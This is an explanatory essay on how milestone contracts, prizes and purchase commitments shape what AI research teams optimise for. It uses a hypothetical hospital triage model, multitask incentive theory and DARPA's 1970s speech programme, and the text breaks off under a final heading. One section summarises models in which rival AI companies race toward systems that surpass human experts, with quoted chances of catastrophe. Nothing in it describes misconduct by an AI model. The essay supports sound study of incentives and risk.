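# How milestone-based payment shapes what AI research teams optimize for

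## How milestone contracts, prizes and purchase commitments pay for research

Under milestone-based payment, a funder pays a research team when it shows an agreed result, whereas an ordinary grant pays for the work whatever comes of it. Governments and foundations pay for results in AI through prizes and through contracts with payments at agreed points. A third method, best known from vaccines, is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist. Paying for results appeals to funders because they spend less on failure. But a funder sees only a test of success, on a particular day and under particular conditions, and so may be paying for a good demonstration rather than a result that holds up outside the test.

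Economists divide research funding into push and pull. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a research group at the University of Chicago, defines "push" as funding for inputs, as with research grants, and "pull" as rewards tied to outputs and outcomes. In a Dartmouth article, its co-director Christopher Snyder describes grants as paying for attempts and market-based incentives as paying for success. Any pull scheme needs an acceptance test to determine whether a team has met the milestone, won the prize or satisfied the specification.

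In a hypothetical project, a team wants to build a triage model for hospital emergency departments. The software would read the nurse's intake note and the patient's vital signs, then flag patients who need a doctor at once. The funder has $10 million, and the team expects to spend about that much over two years. To meet the target, the model must catch 95% of urgent cases, measured on the records of 1,000 patients who turned out to need urgent care, and stay within a cap on false alarms.

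| Form of payment | Who sets the target | Who runs the acceptance test | What triggers the money | Who bears the cost of failure | What follows payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the team, in its proposal | Usually nobody; the funder reads reports | The award itself | The funder | The team accounts for its spending |
| Cost-reimbursement contract | The funder | The funder checks the work, auditors the bills | Allowable costs | The funder, up to any ceiling | A final audit |
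| Milestone contract | Funder and team together | The funder's programme manager | Written acceptance of a milestone | The team, for overruns and missed milestones | The next milestone or phase, or the end |
| Inducement prize | The sponsor alone | Judges or a scoring server | Winning | The entrants | Often no further duty |
| Advance market commitment | The funder, in a specification | An assessor, then the buyers | Each eligible sale | The developer | More sales, under a price cap |

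### Grants and cost-reimbursement contracts

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, defines a grant in its training slides *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026) as a transfer of something of value for a public purpose, with no substantial government involvement expected during the work. A grant recipient's duties are largely financial. For example, ARPA-H (2025), a US health research agency, makes its grant recipients responsible for receiving, spending and accounting for everything it pays them.

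Replacing payment by result with a grant does not by itself produce a reliable system. The triage team might get $5 million at the start of each year. If the finished model catches only 80% of urgent cases, the team reports that and keeps the money. It has little reason to hide the bad score, apart from hopes of another grant. But it also has no financial reason to look for faults, and the funder may never learn that the model does badly with children.

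Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the funder pays the contractor's allowable costs. The triage team would bill about $417,000 a month. If the work costs $12 million, the funder covers the extra $2 million or stops paying at a ceiling agreed beforehand. Auditors check payroll and computing bills, so the team's invoices can pass even if its model fails on night shifts.

### Milestone contracts

A milestone contract pays fixed sums for agreed results. It is one kind of fixed-price contract, so the contractor pays for any overrun. US agencies often write milestone contracts as "other transaction agreements", which fall outside ordinary procurement rules. DARPA's slides list the federal acquisition regulations and cost accounting standards among the rules that do not apply. Laws against false claims still apply, so a team commits an offence if it fakes a result, though not if it builds a model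 to suit the test.

Under ARPA-H's *Sample Other Transaction (OT) Agreement* (2026), the agency and the research team agree a schedule in which each milestone has a due date, a fixed payment, a list of deliverables and "exit criteria" (a brief description of the technical event the team must achieve). The team submits a report for each milestone. Within 14 days, the agency's programme manager or a technical representative accepts it in writing or rejects it with a list of deficiencies. The team can request payment once the report is accepted, and gets a reasonable chance to correct and resubmit a rejected report. The report must allow the agency to "reasonably verify" the milestone, but this procedure does not require anyone outside the team to run the software.

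Milestone payments do not always depend on technical success. ARPA-H's *Payable Milestones* (2024), a set of slides for prospective contractors, advises that a team should still be paid if the technology fails, so long as it did the work needed to be fully prepared. One sample milestone pays $50,000 for a kickoff meeting, hiring and a start on subcontracts. DARPA teaches the same principle. In its example of 13 milestones over 36 months, the contractor earns about $12.2 million of government money by completing the prototype tests and capturing the data, without having to reach a particular score. However, DARPA's instructions to proposers, *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), ask for milestones that relate directly to a programme's technical metrics.

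A team paid for passing a hard test has a reason to make the test easier. Paying the team for running the test, whatever the result, removes that reason and so better protects the quality of the evidence, but the funder sometimes pays for a failure.

Both agencies also offer "expenditure-based" milestones, which are closer to cost reimbursement. According to ARPA-H's slides, the agency pays actual costs once the team reaches the milestone. According to DARPA's, the agency pays the agreed sum, and later milestones are adjusted to reflect spending. DARPA's slides describe treating the arrangement as a cost-reimbursement contract as a misconception.

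Suppose the schedule for the triage model pays $1 million at month 3 for a plan and data agreements, $2 million at month 9 for a working prototype, $3 million at month 15 for catching 90% of urgent cases and $4 million at month 24 for catching 95%. A team that meets every milestone receives $10 million, so it keeps $2 million if the work costs $8 million and loses $2 million if it costs $12 million. If the model catches only 93% of urgent cases in month 23, the team must gain two percentage points by month 24 to receive the final $4 million.

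A model could pass the final test and still work poorly in practice. The 1,000 records may come from the same three hospitals that supplied the training data, so the score would be weak evidence of how the model would perform at a fourth. Or the model may have learned to spot a phrase that nurses type only after they have called a doctor, in which case it would do very well on old records but fail in live use.

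A funder has less influence over a team once it has paid. In ARPA-H's sample agreement, the provisions that remain in force after the agreement ends cover matters such as records, disputes and intellectual property, but they don't require the team to maintain the system. Damages are limited to the amount the agency has paid out. A team that hopes for more work still has some reason to care how its model behaves after the test. DARPA often runs programmes in phases separated by a stage gate, where it drops some teams and keeps funding others. It may also award a follow-on production contract without a new competition, but only to a participant that completed the whole prototype project.

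### Inducement prizes

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor offers to whoever first, or best, meets a stated goal. The sponsor publishes the goal, the rules and a deadline. Teams enter at their own expense, judges or an automatic scorer rank the entries, and the sponsor pays the winner. Unlike a milestone contract, a prize does not require the sponsor to guess beforehand which team is good.

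Suppose twenty teams each spend $1 million on the triage problem, and the sponsor pays $10 million to the best entry that reaches 95%. The sponsor pays nothing until the end, so each team needs another source of cash, and nineteen of them never recover their costs from the prize.

Picking the best of many entries also tends to overstate the winner's performance. Suppose all twenty models truly catch 94% of urgent cases. On 1,000 records, chance alone moves each score by about 0.75 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the models' errors are independent, the top score will average about 95.4%, so the sponsor may pay for a 95% model and get one that catches 94%. Retesting the winner on fresh records before payment, if the rules allow it, would usually expose the gap.

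### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a specification. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the version designed for vaccines. Donors pledge to top up the price of a new vaccine that meets technical benchmarks, provided the firm sets its own price close to the cost of making one more dose. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, by the same economists, describes a fund that pays a set subsidy on each unit bought until the money runs out.

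The product must therefore meet the specification and attract customers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping* relies heavily on the specification, stating that eligibility criteria defined at the outset guarantee that winning proposals address consumers' needs. Kremer and colleagues take a more cautious and more convincing view. For products far from completion, they want the buying countries to pay part of the price, because a product can meet the technical specification and still be something nobody needs.

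Suppose the triage model meets its specification at month 24. Hospitals then pay $1 per patient and the fund adds $5, up to 2 million patients. At 500,000 patients a year, the fund pays out the last of its $10 million six years after the project began, and the team has to finance all the development itself. If doctors find the model slow or its alarms tiresome, they stop using it and the subsidy stops too. Rare errors are harder to notice. A model that makes one serious error in every 10,000 patients will make 200 over the life of the fund. Spread over fifty hospitals and four years, that is one per hospital per year, so no single hospital is likely to see a pattern.

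The Center for Global Development's *Case for More Pull Financing* explains that a funder pays nothing if the innovation never arrives, but can't be certain when it will have to pay if the innovation does arrive. Sayed and Snyder show in a theoretical model that pull funding selects firms with a better chance of success, but lets them collect extra profit both on their costs and on that better chance.

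### Benchmarks and Goodhart's law

In AI, the acceptance test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Developers who have the questions can train on them, so careful funders use a hidden test set, which teams cannot see before scoring. This prevents teams from memorising the answers, but if the hidden records come from the same hospitals as the training data, the score doesn't show whether the system works at other hospitals. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection, because teams learn a little about the test's contents from each score they receive.

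Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A 95% catch rate is decent evidence that a team has built a good triage model when no money depends on the figure, but once $4 million does, the team has reason to try whatever raises it, including changes that help no patient.

The two qualities most at risk are reliability and safety. Reliability is a system's tendency to keep working over time and in conditions the test didn't cover, such as after a hospital redesigns its intake form. Safety is its tendency not to cause serious harm through failure, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal. A model can be reliable but unsafe if, for example, it consistently rates heart attacks in young women as minor.

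### What it costs to show that a failure is rare

Establishing a peak score takes relatively few trials. If the triage model catches 950 of 1,000 urgent patients, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Rare failures take far more trials to measure.

Suppose a grave error happens with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

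(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3 and a bound of about 3/n. With no grave error in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a grave error. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

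This problem is worse for small groups. If 20 of the 1,000 test patients are on dialysis and the model makes no errors on those 20, its error rate for dialysis patients could still be around 14%. The formula also applies only to conditions like those in the sample, so even thirty thousand records from one hospital do not bound the error rate at another.

If doctors charge $50 to review each case, the 1,000-case test costs $50,000 and the 30,000-case test costs $1.5 million, or 15% of the project. Under a fixed price, the team pays for testing out of its own margin, and the extra trials can only turn up reasons for the funder to withhold payment, so the team has little financial reason to run them unless the exit criteria require it. Economists treat this as a case of the multitasking problem, in which paying for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

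### Who pays for AI research this way

DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), a model contract, sets a fixed payment for each milestone accomplished. CLARA, a current AI programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, uses such agreements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project. The programme aims for assurance, a form of dependability that DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines as verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks.

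ARPA-H pays as teams achieve technical milestones, and moves money elsewhere when they do not deliver.

In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research teams with milestone-based funding. In September it added a topic called "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". Teams propose their own milestones and exit criteria, which NSF reviews and may negotiate. NSF expects to pay up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months, then up to $50 million a year for the teams that pass a go/no-go review. Teams may ask to renegotiate milestones as the technology changes, which helps them avoid pursuing outdated targets but also gives them a way to make difficult ones easier.

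Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses push funding in its standard research contract, under which it pays an "Approved Cost" for carrying out a project (ARIA, 2024). It is also preparing a prize competition within *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million on secure cooperation between AI agents. From early 2027, teams are to run small businesses staffed by AI agents in a physical arena, competing for a prize pool of several million pounds. Other teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

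## Why paying for what can be measured moves effort away from what cannot

The more hours a research team spends raising its test score, the fewer it has left to find out why the system fails at night. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of that choice. It opens with the debate over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by score to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measured those skills perfectly.

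### The multitask model

In the model, a "principal" (here the funder) hires an "agent" (the research team) to do several tasks. The team decides once how much effort to put into each. Its efforts, written t₁, t₂ and so on, cost it C(t) and bring the funder an expected benefit of B(t). The funder cannot see effort, only a score for each task that equals the effort plus a random error. It pays a fixed fee plus a bonus for each point of score. The team dislikes risk, and the funder is indifferent to it.

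The team adds effort to a task until one more unit would cost it as much as the bonus brings in. Knowing this, the funder can work out the bonus rates that give the two sides the largest joint gain:

α = (I + r[C_ij]Σ)⁻¹B′

- α is the list of bonus rates, one for each task.
- B′ is the list of what the funder gains from one more unit of effort on each task.
- r measures how strongly the team dislikes risk.
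- Σ is a table (a matrix) of the variances of the errors in the scores and of how far those errors move together.
- [C_ij] is a table of how far one more unit of effort on task j raises the cost of further effort on task i.
- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse, which plays the part of division.

If every score is exact, Σ is zero and the rule reduces to α = B′, so the funder pays what each unit of effort is worth. If the scores contain independent errors and the tasks do not affect each other's cost, each bonus is B_i/(1 + rC_iiσ_i²), where σ_i² is the variance of the error in that score. A noisier score should carry a smaller bonus, because the noise makes the team's income depend more on luck.

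Now suppose there are two tasks and the second has no score at all. The best bonus for the first becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

C₁₂ is positive when the two tasks compete for the same effort. The funder then has to subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces from the value of the measured task. Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and the first score is exact. The best bonus is 1 if the tasks are unrelated (C₁₂ = 0), falls to 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5, and approaches zero as C₁₂ approaches 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus rises to 1.5. The case for paying by benchmark score therefore depends heavily on whether work on the benchmark helps or hinders the work that the benchmark leaves out.

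Milestone contracts fit the model imperfectly. In the model, every point of score earns a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A milestone contract pays a lump sum when the team crosses a threshold, perhaps two years after the work began. This probably strengthens the incentive to raise the score when the team is just below the threshold and removes it once the team has crossed.

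### Dividing effort between a demonstration and reliability

Suppose a team puts effort a into demonstrated performance and effort s into reliability. Its cost is (a + s − 4)²/2 and the value to the funder is a × s, so even an excellent demonstration is worth nothing if the team puts no effort into reliability. The cost is lowest at four units of total effort because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit and need incentives only to go beyond it.

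In the table, r is 1 and the performance score has an error variance of 0.1. The reliability score has a variance of 0.1 when the measure is good and 2 when it is noisy. The joint gain is the value minus the costs of effort and risk.

| Payment | a | s | Value | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bonus of 3 on a | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.45 | −4.95 |
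| Bonus of 3 on both, good measure of s | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 6.85 |
| Bonus of 3 on both, noisy measure of s | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 4.5 | 9.45 | −1.7 |
| Bonus of 0.77 on both, noisy measure of s | 2.385 | 2.385 | 5.69 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 4.77 |

Under a flat fee, the team does four units of work and does not mind how it divides them, so the funder asks for two on the demonstration and two on reliability. With a bonus of 3 per unit of demonstration work, the team adds effort until the burden of another unit would outweigh the bonus, which happens at seven units. It puts all seven into the demonstration because reliability earns nothing, and the funder pays 21 in bonuses for a system with no value. If the same bonus applies to both kinds of work, the team still does seven units and earns 21, but it is willing to split them evenly, which raises the value to 12.25.

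If the funder pays for both scores, errors in measuring s add risk to the team's income. With a bonus of 3 on each score, the variance of that income is nine times the sum of the two error variances, and the cost of risk is half the variance. A noisy reliability score raises this cost from 0.9 to 9.45. The team will want a higher fixed fee to compensate, which makes the arrangement worse than flat pay. If the two bonus rates must be equal, the funder does best by cutting both to 0.77, but this beats the flat fee only slightly. Rare failures can cause such noise because a test of ordinary size will usually miss them, so a bonus for a clean record would mostly reward luck.

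The example exaggerates in one respect. Because an hour on the demonstration is a perfect substitute for an hour on reliability, the slightest gap in pay moves everything: with bonuses of 3 and 2.9, the team would again choose seven and zero. Real teams shift more gradually. But Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the underlying result for a home-remodelling contractor whose work is worthless without some unmeasured care and who can move effort freely between tasks. The best linear contract for such a contractor is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. (A fixed price in this sense is simply pay that does not vary with the score. Whether the contractor or the funder should bear cost overruns is a separate question.)

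### Conditions that protect unmeasured work

Sometimes one score captures both kinds of effort. Suppose the system must keep running throughout the test, so the score equals the smaller of the two efforts, a and s. A bonus of 6 per point then leads the team to choose 3.5 of each, for the same total payment of 21, and the funder needs only one measurement. The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition in which teams lost points for errors, worked somewhat like this. The hard part is building a test in which unreliability actually lowers the score.

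Expected future sales can also replace the missing bonus for reliability. If the team expects each unit of reliability to bring later sales worth 3, a bonus of 3 on the demonstration alone produces the even split. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about ownership. Someone who owns the asset has a reason to look after it, so they can safely be given strong short-term incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A team that keeps its system and has to sell it is in the franchisee's position. But this only works if buyers notice the failures, which is unlikely when failures are rare and spread over many buyers.

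Professional motives matter too, since a team that worked only for extra pay would do nothing under flat pay. But a large bonus can outweigh those motives. In the example, a team that valued each unit of reliability at 2 for its own sake would still put all its effort into a demonstration that paid 3.

A funder can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when tasks can be separated, it is best to give the easily measured ones to one agent with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak incentives. In AI research, that could mean a milestone contract for the developer and a flat fee for an independent group that looks for failures. This would not help with reliability that has to come from the original design, because the developer has to do that work. For that work, the funder may do better with rules, such as a required test or record of failures,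 than with another bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is mostly about which contracts firms choose. Among makers of electronic components, for example, how hard it was to measure an individual's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. This finding fits their model, but it does not show what happens to a research team's work when the team's pay changes.

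### When to pay for success

The timing of payment matters as well as the choice of measure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a team that can repeat a known method or try a new one over two periods. Suppose the known method succeeds 55% of the time. The new one is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% success rate, so its first trial has a 50% chance of success. A team that tries the new method, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure can expect 1.185 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.10 from using the known method throughout. If the funder pays only for success in the first period, the team will choose the known method, because 55% is better than 50%. If the funder pays only for success in the second, trying the new method first is the better choice, because it raises the chance of payment from 55% to 68.5%.

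In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that gets the team to explore pays nothing for early success and rewards late success, so a team that fails and then succeeds earns more than one that succeeds and then fails. The contract may even reward early failure when the new method fails much more often than the old one, because an early failure is then evidence that the team tried the new method.

The funder must also commit to the later payment, through a contract or its reputation. A series of short contracts costs more, and if the new method is expensive enough for the team, no series of them will get the team to try it. Stage gates that threaten dismissal after a poor first period discourage idleness, but they also make the known method more attractive, and either effect can be larger.

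*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these predictions on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, lemonade colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the "previous manager" recommended a decent strategy in the business district, but the best strategy was to sell at the school with a quite different recipe.

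In the first three groups, 51 people received a fixed wage, 46 received half of all their profits, and 47 received half of their profits from the last ten periods only. In the final period, 60% of the fixed-wage group were at the school, compared with 40% of the profit-share group and just over 80% of the delayed-reward group. Average profits per period were 102 francs (the experiment's currency) for the fixed-wage group, 96 for the profit-share group and 111 for the delayed-reward group. The profit-share group spent about half of the first ten periods in the default location, adjusting the old recipe. The fixed-wage group explored more but worked less carefully, spending an average of 24 seconds on each decision, against 30 and 31 seconds in the other two groups.

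Two other groups received delayed rewards, but the experiment ended early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. In the group that received no compensation for missing this threshold, only 45% of the people who continued finished at the school. In the group that received 250 francs for missing it, 65% did. The evidence that compensation helped is weaker than the evidence that the threat of early termination did harm, because the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Ederer and Manso counted the people whose experiment had ended early.

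These results are stronger evidence against early targets than against payment by result, since delayed performance pay did better than a fixed wage. They support contracts that pay for completed work early on and for success only later. But profit was both the measure and the goal in the lemonade game. Nobody could raise it by making a product that failed after the session, so the experiment did not test the multitasking problem.

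Evidence from working scientists supports the same conclusion. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two American funders of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit organisation, typically supports a scientist for five years, usually renews the award at least once and lets the scientist change direction. If it ends an appointment, it phases out the money over two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gave three-year grants for specified projects with defined deliverables, and was less forgiving at renewal.

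Azoulay and his co-authors compared how output changed over time for 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 348 winners of early-career prizes who relied largely on NIH. They excluded people without a reasonable match and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so a review at three years would have missed the gain.

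HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and some of them might have moved into new areas anyway. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH money. Both organisations pay for research in advance, so the comparison concerns short reviews and fixed deliverables more than milestone payments. Citations measure attention and are only loosely related to whether a result is reliable.

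### When only the team knows how far it has got

A funder often has to rely on a team's own reports of its progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports. In their model, a project needs one or more breakthroughs, and the team can secretly divert money to its own purposes instead of working towards a breakthrough.

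With a single breakthrough, the funder should set a deadline of

T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − c)/φ)

where λ is the rate at which honest work produces breakthroughs, Π the value of success, c the running cost and φ the team's private benefit from diverting the money. If a breakthrough takes a year of honest work on average, success is worth $10 million, the project costs $2 million a year and diversion is worth $1 million a year to the team, the deadline is about 2.1 years. The reward starts at about $3.1 million and falls steadily to $1 million, so that the team has no reason to delay. There is a one-in-eight chance that the funder will stop a good project, but a longer deadline would mean paying the team more to keep it honest.

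Suppose instead that the project needs two breakthroughs and only the team can see the first. If the funder sets only a final deadline, a team that has not made the first breakthrough will stop trying as the date approaches. If the funder also sets a fixed deadline for the first breakthrough and dismisses any team that has not made it by then, a team without it will falsely claim to have made it.

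Green and Taylor's best contract uses a "soft" deadline. The funder guarantees support until that date, then asks whether the team has made the first breakthrough. If the team says yes, it gets a fairly short, firm deadline for finishing. If it says no, it goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at any moment, with a constant probability, until the team reports progress. A team without progress has reason to admit it, because claiming a breakthrough would bring a short deadline that it would probably miss. A team with progress prefers to report it and escape the risk of cancellation. The funder also does better if each report requires a little time or paperwork from the team.

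Green and Taylor know of no funder that announces random cancellation, though they note that American research agencies are often vague about the penalty for a late report. They also assume that final success is genuine and visible to everyone, which is a large assumption for an AI system that has passed a benchmark. They describe a model by the economist Felipe Varas in which a team can finish sooner by lowering quality. Under certain conditions in that model, random cancellation is again the best response, and a firm deadline makes matters worse. Varas's model may be more relevant to funders who care about reliability.

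More recent theory gives further reasons to doubt firm dates. Kim and Taylor (2025), in *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, compare a direct attempt at a problem with a longer route that includes an observable milestone. The milestone makes the team easier to monitor, but the simpler direct attempt becomes more attractive as the deadline approaches. In a model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the sponsor responds to a late setback by choosing at random between cancelling the project and extending it, so a project can run far beyond its schedule and still be cancelled.

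### Competition between teams

Prizes and stage gates also make teams compete. Suppose two teams each have four units of effort, and the funder gives a prize to whichever gives the better demonstration. If both spend two units on performance and two on reliability, each wins half the time. Either could improve its chances by moving a little effort from reliability to performance, and the other would have to do the same to keep up. Both end up spending all four units on performance and still win half the time, but the funder gets a system worth nothing.

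The 2016 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applies this concern to AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) summarizes the model as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The paper also estimates how much of the hurry comes from rivalry. Gan uses "prize" to mean commercial leadership of the AI industry, not an award from a funder.

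In Gan's model, each AI company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would destroy the value of all. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The hurdle is about 8.3% a month when there are three companies (N = 3), the monthly discount rate r is 0.25%, each month's lead gives an advantage κ of 0.075 in the contest, and the prize makes up half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5). Discounting future profits contributes 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points come from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The contest contributes the remaining 7.5 points. A rule that bound all three companies to a common pace would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, because no company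 could gain on the others.

In the calibrated model, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Removing only the contest would close 91% of the gap in risk. If the companies already counted all the danger from their own research, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

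The contest's large share is partly a result of the method. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then sets κ to the value that produces that share. The contest term therefore accounts for whatever the other two forces do not explain. The figures illustrate how rivalry could dominate, but they do not measure how far it does.

A funder's prize would normally be worth far less than commercial leadership, but the same distinction applies to its design. A prize for the first or best team rewards getting ahead of rivals. Paying a fixed amount to every team that meets a standard avoids this, although it costs more if several succeed. Gan's model also suggests that requiring more safety work has a limited effect alone. The model normally holds safety research at 5% of each company's computing power. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every company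 without ending the contest, the companies increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Combining the 25% share with a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%.

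## DARPA's speech and translation programmes: contracts with a target score

In 1971 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA a year later) began Speech Understanding Research (SUR), a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. It is the first clear case of a government paying AI teams to work towards a written target score. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had written that most people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, treats the target score as a reply to Pierce.

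### The targets of 1971

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), led the panel that wrote the targets. According to KubeDojo, the panel considered asking for systems that could handle a 10,000-word vocabulary over a telephone line by 1973, but decided three years was too short and settled for about 1,000 words, a good microphone and a deadline of 1976. Its members included Raj Reddy of CMU and William Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), whose laboratories then competed to meet the targets.

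Even so, the target was hard. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called it highly ambitious because almost nobody had experience with connected speech. The panel itself gave the teams only "a moderate chance of success".

According to *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, the system had to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American in a quiet room. The team could tune it slightly to each speaker, had a little freedom to choose the vocabulary, and could use "a highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and run in a few times real time on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second. The researchers counted a sentence as understood if the system produced the right database query, even if it got a word wrong.

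### The systems and their scores

CMU built two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, to handle requests about a collection of documents. BBN's HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") answered questions about travel plans, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built a system for data retrieval. A fifth system, from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), never became fully operational on a large vocabulary.

The table gives the results from the end of the programme in 1976, as Erman and colleagues report them. The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next at any point in a sentence. Hearsay-II has two values because CMU tested it with two grammars.

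| System | Test | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Many speakers | No figure set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

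Only Harpy clearly met the target. It misunderstood about 9 of 184 sentences, or about 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test was large enough to show an error rate below 10% on sentences of that kind. Hearsay-II's 9% comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, so its true rate could have been from 1% to 29%. Reddy gives 16%, from about 100 sentences of training data.

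The speed target was set for a computer far faster than CMU's. According to KubeDojo, Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech on CMU's machine, so a three-second request took four minutes.

### How a restricted grammar helped Harpy

Before Harpy was used, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of every word and the rules for how sounds change between words into a single network of 15,000 points. Each path through the network represented the sound sequence of a permitted sentence. Harpy matched incoming speech against the network from left to right, at each step keeping the paths that scored close to the best one and dropping the rest. With this method, called beam search, Harpy typically checked only about 3% of the points. Harpy could return only sentences that were already in the network, whatever the speaker said.

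Erman and colleagues illustrate the network with a grammar of seven words. Every sentence starts with "please", then "help" or "show", then "me" or "us". Sentences with "show" end in "everything" or "something". The grammar permits six sentences, and the recogniser never has to choose between more than two words. If any word could follow any other, it would have seven choices at every step, and there would be 2,401 possible four-word sentences instead of four.

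A branching factor of 33 allows about 1.3 billion six-word sentences, while HWIM's branching factor of 196 allows about 57 trillion. If a recogniser had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preferring any particular wrong word to the right one, independently each time, it would get a whole six-word sentence right 83% of the time when 33 words can come next, but only 31% when 196 can. HWIM's poor score is therefore weak evidence that BBN had built a worse recogniser.

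CMU saw the same effect when it varied the vocabulary and the grammar separately. Hearsay-II misunderstood 2 of 34 sentences with 250 words and a tight grammar, 4 with 1,011 words and the same type of grammar, and 7 with 250 words and a looser grammar. The numbers are small, but vocabulary size, the most quotable part of the 1971 target, seems to have mattered less than the tightness of the grammar, for which the panel had set no number.

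Branching factor is a rough measure. Erman and colleagues give 10 in one table and 33 in another for what appears to be the same language. They also note that a language that allows very many words at a few points can be easier than one that allows a moderate number at every point.

### A narrow task and a useful method

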